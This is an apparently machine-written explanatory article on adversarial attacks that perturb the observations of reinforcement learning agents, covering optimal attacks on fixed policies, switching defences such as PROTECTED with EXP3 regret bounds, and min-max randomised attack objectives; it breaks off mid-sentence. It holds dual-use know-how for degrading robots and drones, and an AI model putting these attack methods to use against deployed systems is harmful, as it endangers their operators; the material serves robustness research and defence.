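# Attacking reinforcement learning agents that switch among policies at test time

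## What does it mean to attack a reinforcement learning agent through its observations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. After training, the agent usually runs with its parameters frozen and acts on the observations it receives from its sensors. An attacker who can alter those observations can therefore change what the agent does without modifying the agent itself, and research since 2017 has shown that very small alterations are often enough.

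Most attacks of this kind target a victim with one fixed policy. Some newer defences keep several policies and shift towards whichever earns the most reward, which changes the attacker's problem considerably. We start with the fixed case because the switching case is harder and builds on it.

### States, actions and returns

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and researchers often use it to test attacks. According to Farama's *Walker2D*, its reference page in the Gymnasium software library, the robot's state consists of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles, and nine velocities. An action is six torques, one for each joint, each between −1 and 1. After every action, the simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new state and a reward. The reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for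 large torques.

An episode is one run from start to finish, and H is its length in steps. For Walker2d, H is 1,000, or eight simulated seconds, though the episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian. The return is the total reward over the episode. Over a full episode, a robot that stands still gets a return of about 1,000, and one that walks at three metres per second gets about 4,000.

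A policy π is the agent's rule for acting. It gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s, and for robots like this one it is normally a neural network. The environment's transition rule, p(s′|s, a), gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the transition rule and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

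### The attack model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave observation attacks the form that later work has mostly kept, the state-adversarial MDP. Each step has four parts:

1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. The attacker reads s and picks a false state ŝ = ν(s), where ν is the attack.
3. The victim receives ŝ instead of s and draws an action a from π(·|ŝ).
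4. The environment pays r(s, a) and moves on according to p(·|s, a), both of which depend on the true state.

Because of the fourth part, the attacker cannot directly change the physical world. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a false GPS reading does not move the car, but the car plans its route from the wrong place and hits a wall. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), who present *Gimitest*, a tool for testing such policies, describe a spacecraft that fires its thrusters late and crashes because its altimeter reads too high.

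The attacker must choose ŝ from a set B(s) of states near s, because the problem would be trivial if the attacker could show the victim anything. B(s) usually contains every ŝ that differs from s by at most ε in each coordinate, and ε is called the attacker's budget. For MuJoCo robots, the limit applies to normalised states, which are rescaled so that angles and velocities are comparable. Typical values of ε are 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for Ant, a four-legged robot with a 111-number state. On Atari video games, Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255, the smallest possible change in an ordinary digital image. The limit applies to each time step separately, so the attacker may change the observation by the full ε a thousand times in one episode.

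Attackers can also tamper with the true state, the victim's actions or its rewards. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats these attacks and observation attacks in one framework. Attackers can also corrupt the data during training, as in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

Image classifiers have a similar weakness, but a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues show this with a three-state example. Each state has one right action, which earns a reward of 1, and a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by 0.99 to the power t. The best policy always picks the right action and has a value of 100. The attacker may show the policy any of the three states in place of the true one, and can always find one whose right action is wrong in the true state, so the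 policy's value falls to 0. A policy that flips a coin in every state has a value of 50, and keeps it under attack because it ignores what it observes. A policy's performance in normal conditions is therefore a poor guide to its performance under attack.

### The return under attack

The quantity that both sides care about is the expected return of policy π under attack ν:

J(π, ν) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

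The victim chooses its actions by applying π to the false states, but its rewards come from the true ones. E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the victim's choice of actions and the environment's transitions. The victim wants J to be high and the attacker wants it low. If ν leaves every state unchanged, J is the ordinary return.

This notation follows *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two kinds of attack. A deterministic attack is a fixed rule that determines the false state from the true state and, possibly, the step number. A randomised attack picks one such rule at random at the start of each episode and uses it until the episode ends. Its J is the average of the J values of the rules it picks from, weighted by their probabilities.

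In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how far attacks can lower J, using 50 episodes per attack. Their Walker2d agent, trained by a standard method without a defence, averaged 4,472 without interference. Random noise within the budget lowered this to 3,007, and an attack trained for the purpose lowered it to 1,086. The trained attack lowered the average even more for Ant, which scored 5,687 without interference, 5,261 under random noise and −872 under the trained attack, which made the robot walk backwards.

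### Why attacking one fixed policy is ordinary reinforcement learning

The trained attack treats a static victim, one that uses the same policy π in every episode, as part of the environment. Like the simulator, the victim helps determine what follows from the attacker's choice of ŝ, so the attacker can combine the two into a new MDP.

The states of this new MDP are the true states s. Its actions are the false states ŝ that the attacker may show, so the set of available actions in state s is B(s). For the transitions, consider what happens once the attacker has picked ŝ. The victim takes action a with probability π(a|ŝ), and the environment then moves to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). Adding up over all the actions the victim might take gives

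p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a).

The victim's action has dropped out, and what remains depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice. That is exactly the Markov property. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, averaged in the same way:

r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a|ŝ) r(s, a).

The attacker's expected return in the new MDP is therefore −J(π, ν), so maximising it minimises J(π, ν). Finding the strongest attack on π means finding the best policy in this MDP, which is a standard reinforcement learning problem.

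The standard theory of MDPs now applies, including the result that some optimal policy is deterministic. The reason is easiest to see by working backwards from the end of the episode. Let V_h(s) be the lowest expected reward to which the attacker can hold the victim from step h onwards, starting in state s. After the last step nothing remains to be earned, so V_{H+1}(s) = 0. Before that,

V_h(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) [ r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) ].

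At each step the attacker compares the permitted false states and shows the one with the lowest total. Randomising among several would give an average of their totals, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. One fixed choice for each state and step is therefore enough, given mild technical conditions that guarantee the minimum exists. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove the corresponding result for endless episodes with discounted rewards, where the same rule works at every step. If the victim remembers earlier observations, the only change is that the attacker's state must include the contents of that memory.

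Many early methods pick the most damaging false state at each step and ignore where it leads. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks myopic. In its illustration, a myopic attacker keeps the victim from its best immediate action, while the strongest attacker steers it over several steps into a trap. The term V_{h+1}(s′) in the recursion accounts for this delayed harm. In the 2021 measurements, the Walker2d agent scored 2,869 and the Ant agent 1,759 under an attack that pushed the victim's action as far as possible from its normal choice at every step, compared with 1,086 and −872 under the trained attack.

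In a small environment, the attacker can solve the recursion exactly. McMahan and colleagues show that with finitely many states, observations, actions and rewards, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Exact methods can't handle a robot with 17 or 111 continuous state variables, but the attacker can still learn by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method that later papers call SA-RL. A second neural network proposes a shift to the state the victim observes, the program clips the shift to the attacker's budget, the victim acts on the shifted state, and the network trains on the negative of the victim's reward. The resulting attack is only approximately optimal, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks.

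This construction depends on the victim's policy π staying fixed. Both p̂ and r̂ are defined in terms of π, so changing π changes the attacker's environment. McMahan and colleagues make this assumption explicit. Their attacker learns over many episodes, in each of which it faces, in effect, a new victim with the same policy.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's policy. Papers differ on what else the attacker knows. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the network's structure and parameters, the training algorithm and information about the environment. In that paper, a black-box attacker has to train a substitute policy and hope that attacks on it also work on the victim. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows the policy but not the environment's transition rule. If the victim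 has several policies, white-box knowledge covers all of them and the rule for choosing among them. Whether the attacker also learns which policy is running in a given episode is a separate assumption that can matter a good deal.

Few real attackers would know this much. Evaluators assume it anyway because they want a figure that holds against every attacker within the budget, and no attacker can push the victim below its return under the strongest possible attack. Testing with a weaker attack can badly overestimate that worst-case return. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an Ant agent to resist learned attacks, and it kept a return of 3,765 under the strongest attack they had. Liu and colleagues report that the same agent falls to 220 under PA-AD, the attack-training method that Sun and colleagues introduced later that year. A return measured under attack is therefore an upper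 estimate of the worst case, and a better attack can lower it.

A static victim is still a common assumption in new work. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack agents that act on camera images using a learned model of the world. The attacker has full access to the policy network but can alter only the incoming image, and the victim's parameters stay frozen.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

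When the victim can change its policy, both the attacker and the victim have choices to make, and we can use game theory to analyze them. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Matching pennies is one of the simplest examples. Two players, Even and Odd, each put down a penny, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. Even wins Odd's penny if the faces match, and otherwise Odd wins Even's.

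Suppose Even has to announce a choice first and says heads. Odd's best response, meaning the optimal strategy against the other side's fixed strategy, is tails, so Even loses a penny, a payoff of −1. Even gets the same payoff by announcing tails. If Odd has to announce first, Even wins a penny, a payoff of +1. The difference between the two payoffs comes entirely from the advantage of moving second.

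The gap closes if the players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the basic options, which game theorists call pure strategies. Let Even show heads with probability p and Odd with probability q. Even's expected payoff is then

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If Even chooses p = ½, the first factor is zero, so Odd cannot make Even lose on average. Odd can likewise keep Even from winning on average by choosing q = ½, which makes the second factor zero. Either player can then announce these probabilities in advance without doing worse, as long as the coin stays hidden.

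John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. If x is the first player's mixed strategy, y the second's, and u(x, y) the expected payoff to the first, then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

This is the minimax theorem, and the number that both sides equal is the value of the game. Without randomisation, we know only that the left side never exceeds the right. Later versions of the theorem cover infinitely many pure strategies, such as all the attacks within a budget ε, under continuity and compactness conditions.

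Randomising helps only against an opponent who can respond. Against a known, fixed strategy, some pure strategy is always a best response, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of pure strategies' payoffs and can't exceed the highest of them. With J as the payoff, deterministic attacks are the attacker's pure strategies and randomised attacks are its mixed ones, so the attacker of a static victim needs only a deterministic attack. A static victim is like an Even who shows heads in every round, regardless of its losses. If the victim can instead change its policy in response to its losses, an attack that is optimal against one of its policies may do little harm to another.

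## How does a victim switch among policies, and what does switching guarantee?

Most defences against observation attacks train one policy to hold up as well as possible under the strongest attack. Liu and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of this aim by its exploitability:

Expl(π) = [max over π′ of min over ν of J(π′, ν)] − min over ν of J(π, ν).

The term in square brackets is the highest worst-case return that any policy can reach, and the last term is the worst-case return of π. The formula considers only the attack that hurts π most, so a policy can have an exploitability of zero and still earn much less than another policy would under a weak attack or no attack. In the three-state example above, a defender who cared only about the worst case would choose the coin-flipping policy and earn 50 instead of 100 when there was no attack.

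Most attacks may well be weak. Protected sensors often limit how frequently and how strongly an attacker can interfere, and a near-optimal attack is hard to learn.

Defenders can change how they train the single policy. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training attacks of a fixed strength are either too destructive or too conservative. They adjust the strength according to how critical they estimate the current state to be, so that the task remains solvable. They report policies that resist a wide range of perturbation sizes without losing performance in normal conditions, but the defender must still use one policy against every attack.

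Liu and colleagues propose a defence that drops that requirement, called PROTECTED (short for "pre-training non-dominated policies towards online adaptation"). The defender trains a small set of policies in advance, and at test time the victim learns from the rewards it collects which policy suits the attack it faces.

### The switching rule

The victim holds K policies and a mixture ω, which starts by giving each policy a probability of 1/K. Each test episode t then has four steps:

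1. The victim draws a policy πᵗ at random from the current mixture ωᵗ.
2. It runs πᵗ for the whole episode and adds up the rewards to get a total Rᵗ.
3. It estimates what each policy would have earned. For the policy it drew, the estimate is Rᵗ divided by the probability of the draw, ωᵗ(πᵗ). For every other policy, the estimate is 0.
4. It adds the estimates to a running total for each policy, and makes each policy's new probability proportional to e^(η × running total), where η is a small positive number, the learning rate.

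The policy networks stay frozen throughout. Only the K probabilities change, so switching costs almost no computation.

This is a version of EXP3, a method for the adversarial bandit problem. A player chooses among K slot machines, an opponent sets the payoffs, and the player sees only the payoff of the machine it picks. Here the machines are the policies and the opponent is the attacker.

The division in step 3 corrects for the victim observing only one policy per episode. Suppose there are five policies and π3 would earn 0.6H in the first episode, where H is the episode length. The victim draws π3 with probability 0.2. If it does, it records 0.6H / 0.2 = 3H for π3, and otherwise it records 0. The average recorded value is 0.6H, which is what π3 would earn. The same holds for a policy that the victim rarely draws, because dividing by a smaller probability gives each of its results more weight.

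The learning rate η determines how quickly the victim comes to favor one policy. For a known number of episodes T and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) sets η to √(2 ln K / (KT)), which is about 0.028 for five policies and 800 episodes. If the victim draws π3 in the first episode and earns 0.6H, the probability of π3 rises only from 20% to about 21.4%, so a clear preference takes many episodes to develop.

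The victim has to draw its policy at random, because an attacker who knew a fixed rule could predict the next policy and pick an attack that defeats it but leaves another policy unharmed. In the general bandit problem, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that such an opponent can make any deterministic player fall behind the best single machine by at least half the maximum payoff per round. How close a real attacker can come to causing this loss depends on how differently the policies react to the same false observations.

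Randomness protects the victim only if the attacker chooses its attack before the victim draws a policy. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) states that the opponent may know the player's algorithm but must fix each round's payoffs before learning which machine the player picks. The guarantee therefore holds even against a white-box attacker that knows all K policies, the switching rule and the current mixture, but it fails if the attacker can see which policy is running and choose the attack accordingly.

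### Regret

The guarantee concerns regret, the reward that the victim loses over T episodes compared with the best single policy in hindsight:

Regret(T) = max over π of Σₜ [ J(π, νᵗ) − J(πᵗ, νᵗ) ].

Here νᵗ is the attack in episode t. It may be strong or weak, may leave the observations unchanged, and may differ from one episode to the next. To have low regret, the victim must therefore do nearly as well as the best policy for whatever attacks occur. If there is no attacker, it must nearly match the best policy for normal conditions, which a worst-case policy usually doesn't.

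When π ranges only over the K policies in the set, Liu and colleagues take from the analysis of EXP3 the bound

average expected regret per episode ≤ 2H √(K ln K / T).

The bound assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so a return over H steps lies between 0 and H. It needs rescaling for a robot like Walker2d, whose reward per step can exceed 1.

For K = 5, K ln K is about 8.05. After 800 episodes the bound is 2H √(8.05/800), or about 0.20H, so on average the victim gives up at most about a fifth of the maximum return. After 10 episodes the bound is 1.79H, which is vacuous because no victim can lose more than H in an episode. The bound first drops below H after 33 episodes. Halving it takes four times as many episodes, so reaching 0.10H takes about 3,200. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect a robot that must not fall in its first few episodes.

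Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove the bound for a player who adds up losses, but PROTECTED's algorithm adds up rewards, and one step of the proof works only for losses. With rewards, any policy the victim draws gains probability as long as it earns something, even if it does badly. An easy fix is for the victim to count the reward it missed, H − Rᵗ, as a loss and lower the probability of the policy it drew. The original EXP3 of 2002 instead mixed in a small amount of uniformly random choice.

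The bound limits only the expected regret, and a single run can go much worse because dividing by a small probability makes the estimates erratic. The variant Exp3.P keeps every probability above a minimum and adds a small bias to the estimates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound for it that holds at any chosen confidence level. For five policies, 800 episodes and 95% confidence, their formula gives 0.87H, which is barely informative.

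In the general bandit problem, no switching rule can guarantee average regret that shrinks faster than 1/√T. For every rule, some opponent forces an average regret of at least H √(K/T) / 20, which is 0.004H in the example. Knowing the number of episodes in advance does lower the constant in the upper bound from 2 to √2, which gives 0.14H in the example. If the attack is unknown but never changes, simpler bandit methods designed for stable payoffs also work.

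### Building the policy set

Low regret within the set is worth little if the set contains only poor policies. Liu and colleagues call the possible shortfall the gap. For a given attack, it is the difference between the return of the best policy of all and the return of the best policy in the set, and the gap of the set is the largest such difference over all attacks, including randomised ones. The victim's average regret against all policies is then at most

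2H √(K ln K / T) + gap.

Adding policies can reduce the gap but always raises the other term. After 800 episodes, that term is 0.13H for three policies and 0.26H for seven. The defender therefore wants as few policies as will keep the gap small.

A policy π is dominated by the set if some mixture of the set's policies earns at least as much as π against every attack. The defender can leave out a dominated policy, because against any attack, the best policy in the mixture earns at least as much as the mixture's average. If π is not dominated, then for every mixture of the others there is some attack against which π earns more.

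Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two attacks, ν1 and ν2, so that each policy is a point in the plane, with its return under ν1 on the horizontal axis and its return under ν2 on the vertical axis. For example, π1 could be at (10, 2), π2 at (3, 9) and π3 at (8, 7). A fourth policy at (6, 5) beats π1 under ν2 and π2 under ν1, so neither π1 nor π2 alone dominates it. But an even mixture of π1 and π2 is at (6.5, 5.5), which dominates the fourth policy because it is better under both attacks. Mixtures of two policies lie on the line segment between their points, and π3 lies above the segment between π1 and π2.

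The defender finds the useful policies one at a time, in a procedure called iterative discovery. Each round adds the policy with the highest score, where the score of a candidate π is

min over ω of max over ν of [ J(π, ν) − J(ω, ν) ],

and J(ω, ν) is the average return of the mixture ω of the policies found so far. The score is the advantage that π keeps, under the attack most favourable to it, over the mixture that best imitates it.

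In the two-attack picture, the procedure starts with π1, the point furthest to the right, because its return of 10 is the highest in the picture. It then adds π2, the highest point, which earns 7 more than π1 under ν2. The third policy it adds is π3, the point furthest from the segment between π1 and π2. π3 earns 1.5 more under each attack than the even mixture of π1 and π2, which is the mixture closest to it. Further rounds look for points beyond the segments that remain on the outer edge.

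The example also shows why the gap has to cover randomised attacks. The victim doesn't need π3 against either attack alone, because π1 is best against ν1 and π2 is best against ν2. But if the attacker flips a fair coin between ν1 and ν2 at the start of each episode, π1 and π2 each earn 6 on average and π3 earns 7.5, so the gap without π3 is 1.5.

The defender stops once the best score is at most some threshold δ, and the gap is then at most δ too. If there are finitely many states, the procedure always stops. The possible returns under each deterministic attack can be divided into intervals of width δ, which gives finitely many combinations of intervals. A new policy must therefore eventually fall into the same combination as an old one, and it can't beat the old one by more than δ against any attack. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the best candidate is unique in every round, the procedure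 reaches a gap of zero at most one round later than the smallest possible set would allow.

These results assume that the defender can solve each round exactly, which is impossible for neural networks. In practice, the defender trains the new policy and an attack together. At each update, the defender finds the existing policy that does best under the current attack, then adjusts the attack to widen the new policy's lead over that policy, and adjusts the new policy to earn more reward under the attack. The resulting attack is one under which the existing policies do badly and a new one could do well, rather than the worst attack for the new policy.

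For Ant, the four-legged robot, the initial policy trains for 5 million steps. Each later policy starts as a copy of the one before it and trains for another 2.5 million, for a total of 15 million steps across five policies. Liu and colleagues report that this takes about twice as long as earlier defences. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a running time of more than 20 hours, which it calls computationally intensive given that the MuJoCo robots are relatively simple.

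### What no switching rule can guarantee

The victim is restricted to a finite set of policies because no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret against every possible policy, as Liu and colleagues prove. More precisely, for any α below 1, no algorithm can guarantee that, under every sequence of attacks, its expected regret against all policies stays below T^α times a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and H.

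The proof uses an environment with three states: good, bad and dummy. The victim starts in the good state and has two actions. One keeps it in the good state, and the other sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 for being in the good state at the last step. The attacker shows the dummy state at every step, so the observations contain no information. The victim has to find a sequence of H correct actions, one for each step, and learns only at the end of each episode whether the whole sequence was right. There are 2^H possible sequences, so finding the right one takes on the order of 2^H episodes, or about a million when an episode has 20 steps. The proof requires that the victim not know beforehand which action is correct at each step.

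Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, found a similar barrier in games where two players act in a shared environment. If the learner sees only the opponent's actions, its regret can be on the order of the smaller of T and 2^H, even when the opponent never changes its strategy. This is because an opponent who remembers the past can imitate an environment with a hidden state, which can take exponentially long to learn. If the opponent discloses its strategy after every episode, the learner can achieve regret that grows only as √T against policies that depend on the current state alone, but the computation remains hard in general, and the victim of an observation attack gets no such disclosure.

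Restricting the victim to a finite set of policies avoids the exponential search at test time, but may make training difficult instead. Liu and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions in which every set of fewer than 2^H policies has a gap of at least 1/4.

In a single step, the two states are equally likely, and each has its own correct action, which earns 1. The attacker either shows the true state or swaps the two. A trusting policy, which acts on the state it is shown, earns 1 if that state is true and 0 if it is swapped. A reversing policy, which acts as if the states were swapped, earns 0 and 1 in those cases. Any other policy is equivalent to a mixture of these two and the two policies that ignore the observation, which earn ½ either way. Either the trusting or the reversing policy makes up at most half of this mixture. Under the attack where that policy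 would earn 1, the mixture earns at most ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

This can repeat for H steps, with a fresh random state each time. The attacker decides separately for each step whether to swap, which gives 2^H possible patterns, each with its own best policy. If the set has fewer than 2^H policies, then for some pattern, no policy in the set gives that pattern's best policy a share above ½. Against that pattern, every policy in the set loses at least ¼.

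The loss of ¼ over a whole episode is only a minimum, and the loss can grow with the maximum return, H. If the set contains only two policies, one that always acts on its observations as given and one that always reverses them, an attacker who swaps the observations in half of the steps limits both to a return of H/2, while a policy fitted to the pattern of swaps earns H.

Both constructions depend on disguising a state as one that calls for very different behaviour. Liu and colleagues point out that small perturbations may not allow this in a robot, where nearby states usually lead to similar rewards and next states. The impossibility result for regret may not apply in such smooth environments, but they have not proved that it doesn't, and they leave open which natural conditions would remove either barrier. Their main experiments used sets of five policies.

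### Other victims that switch

PROTECTED commits to one policy for a whole episode and judges it by its reward. Other switching victims differ on both points. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) describes an early one, which has one policy for normal conditions and one for attacks. A master policy chooses between them at every step or at regular intervals within the episode. Its only input is the advantage, the difference between the victim's observed and expected returns. An unusual advantage can reveal that an attack has started. The method deals with attacks while the agent is learning, whereas PROTECTED's policies are finished before the attacker arrives.

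*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) applies switching to a drone that has to reach its destination without hitting moving obstacles. The policy set contains an ordinary policy and several that trained with an adversary controlling part of each action. The victim can change policy at every time step, and it decides without using the reward. For each policy k, it compares the ordinary policy's value estimates (a neural network's predictions of future reward) on the true observations with policy k's value estimates on the false ones. The distance d_k between the two sets of estimates measures how much the attack disturbs policy k. Each policy's score is the smallest distance divided by its own, so the policy with the smallest distance scores 1.

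The victim then chooses a policy by discounted Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each policy's chance of success, draws one number from each distribution, and uses the policy with the highest number. Older evidence loses weight, which widens the distributions of policies that the victim has not used lately and leads it to try them again when the attack changes. The regret bound that Panda and Guo cite compares the victim with the best policy in each period between changes, whereas EXP3's bound makes a weaker comparison, with one policy for the whole run.

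The weak point is the score, which is a good guide to reward only if a small shift in value estimates means a small loss of return. Panda and Guo assume this holds. Computing the score also requires the true observation, which is available in simulation, but a real victim under attack has only the false one.

EXP3 is also used outside robotics. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026), a coding agent chooses among K "steering policies", which influence how it works on a task. The baseline method uses one steering policy per task and updates the selection probabilities with the loss version of EXP3, so each task corresponds to an episode. The paper's method also uses hints from individual turns within a task, because the final result does not show which steering decisions helped.

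All of these rules face a further problem if the attacker reacts to what the victim did earlier. Regret compares the victim with a single policy facing the attacks that actually happened. A reactive attacker would have attacked that policy differently, so the comparison doesn't show how the victim would have done by using it throughout. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) instead uses policy regret, which accounts for the opponent's reactions. In one of its experiments, a learner picks one of six fixed digit-recognition rules while an adversary adapts how often each digit appears. The learner is compared with the best single rule, with each rule judged on the digit frequencies the adversary would eventually settle on in response to it. PROTECTED's bound covers only ordinary regret, so an attacker who reacts to past episodes could still leave the victim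 worse off than if it had used one well-chosen policy from the start.

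## What should the attacker minimise when the victim can switch?

A switching victim will move to whichever policy still works, so the attacker has to consider the whole policy set. In this example, the victim holds two policies, π1 and π2, and the attacker's budget allows three deterministic attacks, A, B and C. The table gives the victim's expected return J(π, ν) for each pair of policy and attack.

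| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| π2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

For instance, A could shift the reported tilt of a robot's torso forwards and B could shift it backwards, so the attacker can't do both in the same step. C could alternate between the two directions during the episode, which harms both policies moderately.

### Attacks on one policy or on the average

An attacker that trains against π1 chooses A, which lowers π1's return to 0. A static victim using π1 would stay at 0, but a switching victim finds that π2 has a higher return and switches to it, getting 8. If the attacker trains against π2 instead, it chooses B, and the victim switches to π1 and gets 10, the highest return in the table.

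Minimising the average return of the two policies is a mistake because it treats their weights of ½ and ½ as fixed, when the victim will change them in response to the attack. The averages under A, B and C are 4, 6 and 6, so the attacker chooses A and expects the victim to earn 4. But the victim can earn 8 by switching, so the attacker does no better than if it had ignored π2.

If returns can't be negative, an attack that lowers the average return of K policies can still leave the victim a policy that earns up to K times that average. This maximum is reached when one policy earns everything and the others earn nothing, as in Attack A, where the average is 4 and the best return is 8. With five policies, an average of 2 could include a return of 10. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) studies an attacker whose victim chooses among image classifiers, and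 warns that an attack on the classifiers' average can be arbitrarily ineffective.

Averaging works against many randomised defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker faces image classifiers that transform each input at random, and optimises the expected result over those transformations. This expectation is the right target because the distribution of transformations does not depend on the attack. A switching victim, however, changes its mixture of policies in response to the attack, so the attacker has to predict the mixture that will result.

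### The min-max objective

Liu and colleagues propose an objective that does this:

min over ν of max over ω of Σₖ ω(πₖ) J(πₖ, ν).

For each attack ν, the attacker computes the highest return the victim could get against ν with any mixture ω. It then picks the attack for which this return is lowest.

The justification comes from the regret bound for EXP3, under the assumption that the attacker uses the same ν in every episode. Let M(ν) be the return of the best policy in the set under ν. The victim uses one of its K policies in each episode, and none of them earns more than M(ν) on average, so its average return can't exceed M(ν). The regret bound limits how far it can fall below. Over T episodes,

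M(ν) − 2H √(K ln K / T) ≤ average expected return ≤ M(ν).

The two sides converge as T grows, so in a long run the victim earns about M(ν) per episode. An attacker who must choose one attack for the whole run should therefore minimise M(ν).

Only the lower limit depends on how the victim learns. The upper limit holds from the first episode, for any rule that picks one of the K policies per episode, including rules the attacker doesn't know. A low M(ν) is therefore a guarantee for the attacker, and a victim that learns badly only makes the attack easier.

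This objective is less suitable for a short run. If the victim draws π2 with probability w, its expected return under A is 8w. Since w starts at ½, A does more harm than C until w exceeds ¾. An attacker with only a few episodes may therefore prefer A. An attacker that can change its attack as the weights change has other options, which a later section covers.

The maximum over ω is easy to find. For a fixed ν, the sum is linear in the weights, so it is highest when the best policy gets all the weight. The objective is therefore the same as

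min over ν of max over k of J(πₖ, ν).

The attacker needs to know the K policies, but not the victim's learning rate or current mixture. In the example, the victim's best returns under attacks A, B and C are 8, 10 and 6, so C is the best deterministic attack.

Each policy has a more harmful attack than C. π1 earns 6 under C but 0 under A, and π2 earns 6 under C but 2 under B. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) reports the same for its model of image classification, where an attack that works on all classifiers is never optimal against any of them. This doesn't hold for every set of policies. If a fourth attack lowered both returns to 0, it would be the best attack on each policy and on the pair, and the victim would gain nothing by switching. The min-max objective matters when different attacks defeat different policies, and PROTECTED's training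 searches for such policies.

### Why the attacker should randomise

The attacker can do better than C by flipping a fair coin at the start of each episode and using A for heads and B for tails. π1 then earns 0 or 10, and π2 earns 8 or 2, so the victim averages 5 whichever policy it uses.

To see that no other combination does better, let p be the probability of A and 1 − p that of B. The expected returns are

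π1: 10(1 − p)

π2: 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p.

As p rises, π1 earns less and π2 earns more, so the larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at p = ½. Including C would only help the victim, because C gives both policies 6.

Randomising between attacks can help against a switching victim, though it can't help against a static one. The victim can earn 8 against attack A alone by using π2, and 10 against attack B alone by using π1. When the attacker randomises, the victim can't tell in advance which attack is coming, so it must find one policy that does well against the whole mix.

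Both policies average 5 under the optimal attack, so the victim also has nothing useful to learn. Perdomo and Singer define the optimal attack on a set of classifiers in the same way, and note that it makes the attacker indifferent to which classifier the learner chooses. In larger sets, some policies may earn less than the rest under the optimal attack, and the victim then stops using them.

*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) gives an example with two attacks on a set of image classifiers. If the attacker uses them equally often, every classifier is wrong at least half the time. If it uses one of them only 20% of the time, some classifier is right 80% of the time. The paper also proves that an optimal randomised attack needs only a bounded number of deterministic attacks.

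Against a victim with K policies, an optimal attacker needs to randomise among at most K deterministic attacks. Each deterministic attack gives a point whose K coordinates are the returns of the K policies. The attacker can reach any point in the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all these points, by randomising among attacks. The optimum lies on the boundary of this shape, and any boundary point is a mixture of at most K of the points. Against PROTECTED's five policies, the attacker therefore needs at most five attacks and a probability for each.

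The victim must not be able to predict the attacker's coin flips. If the attacker instead alternated between A and B from one episode to the next, each victim policy would still average 5, but a victim that recognised the pattern could average 9 by using π2 against A and π1 against B.

### The victim's best mixture

The victim may also have to choose first. Suppose it announces a mixture that it will use in every episode, with probability w for π1 and 1 − w for π2, and the attacker then picks an attack. The victim's expected returns are

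A: 8(1 − w)

B: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

C: 6.

The lowest of the three values is highest at w = 3/8, where the first two are equal. With weights of 3/8 and 5/8, the victim earns 5 under A, 5 under B and 6 under C, so it is guaranteed at least 5 without learning anything.

Equal weights guarantee only 4, because the attacker would use A. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) similarly concludes that equal probabilities are not always best for image classifiers. It also shows that a random choice among classifiers can't be less robust than the worst one. The same holds for policies, because a single attack can't harm them more than a separate attack on each would. This lower bound on robustness doesn't hold if the victim averages the policies' outputs. A robot that averages the torques of π1 and π2 at every step follows a third policy, whose return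 is hard to predict from theirs.

The victim's guarantee of 5 equals the attacker's, as the minimax theorem requires:

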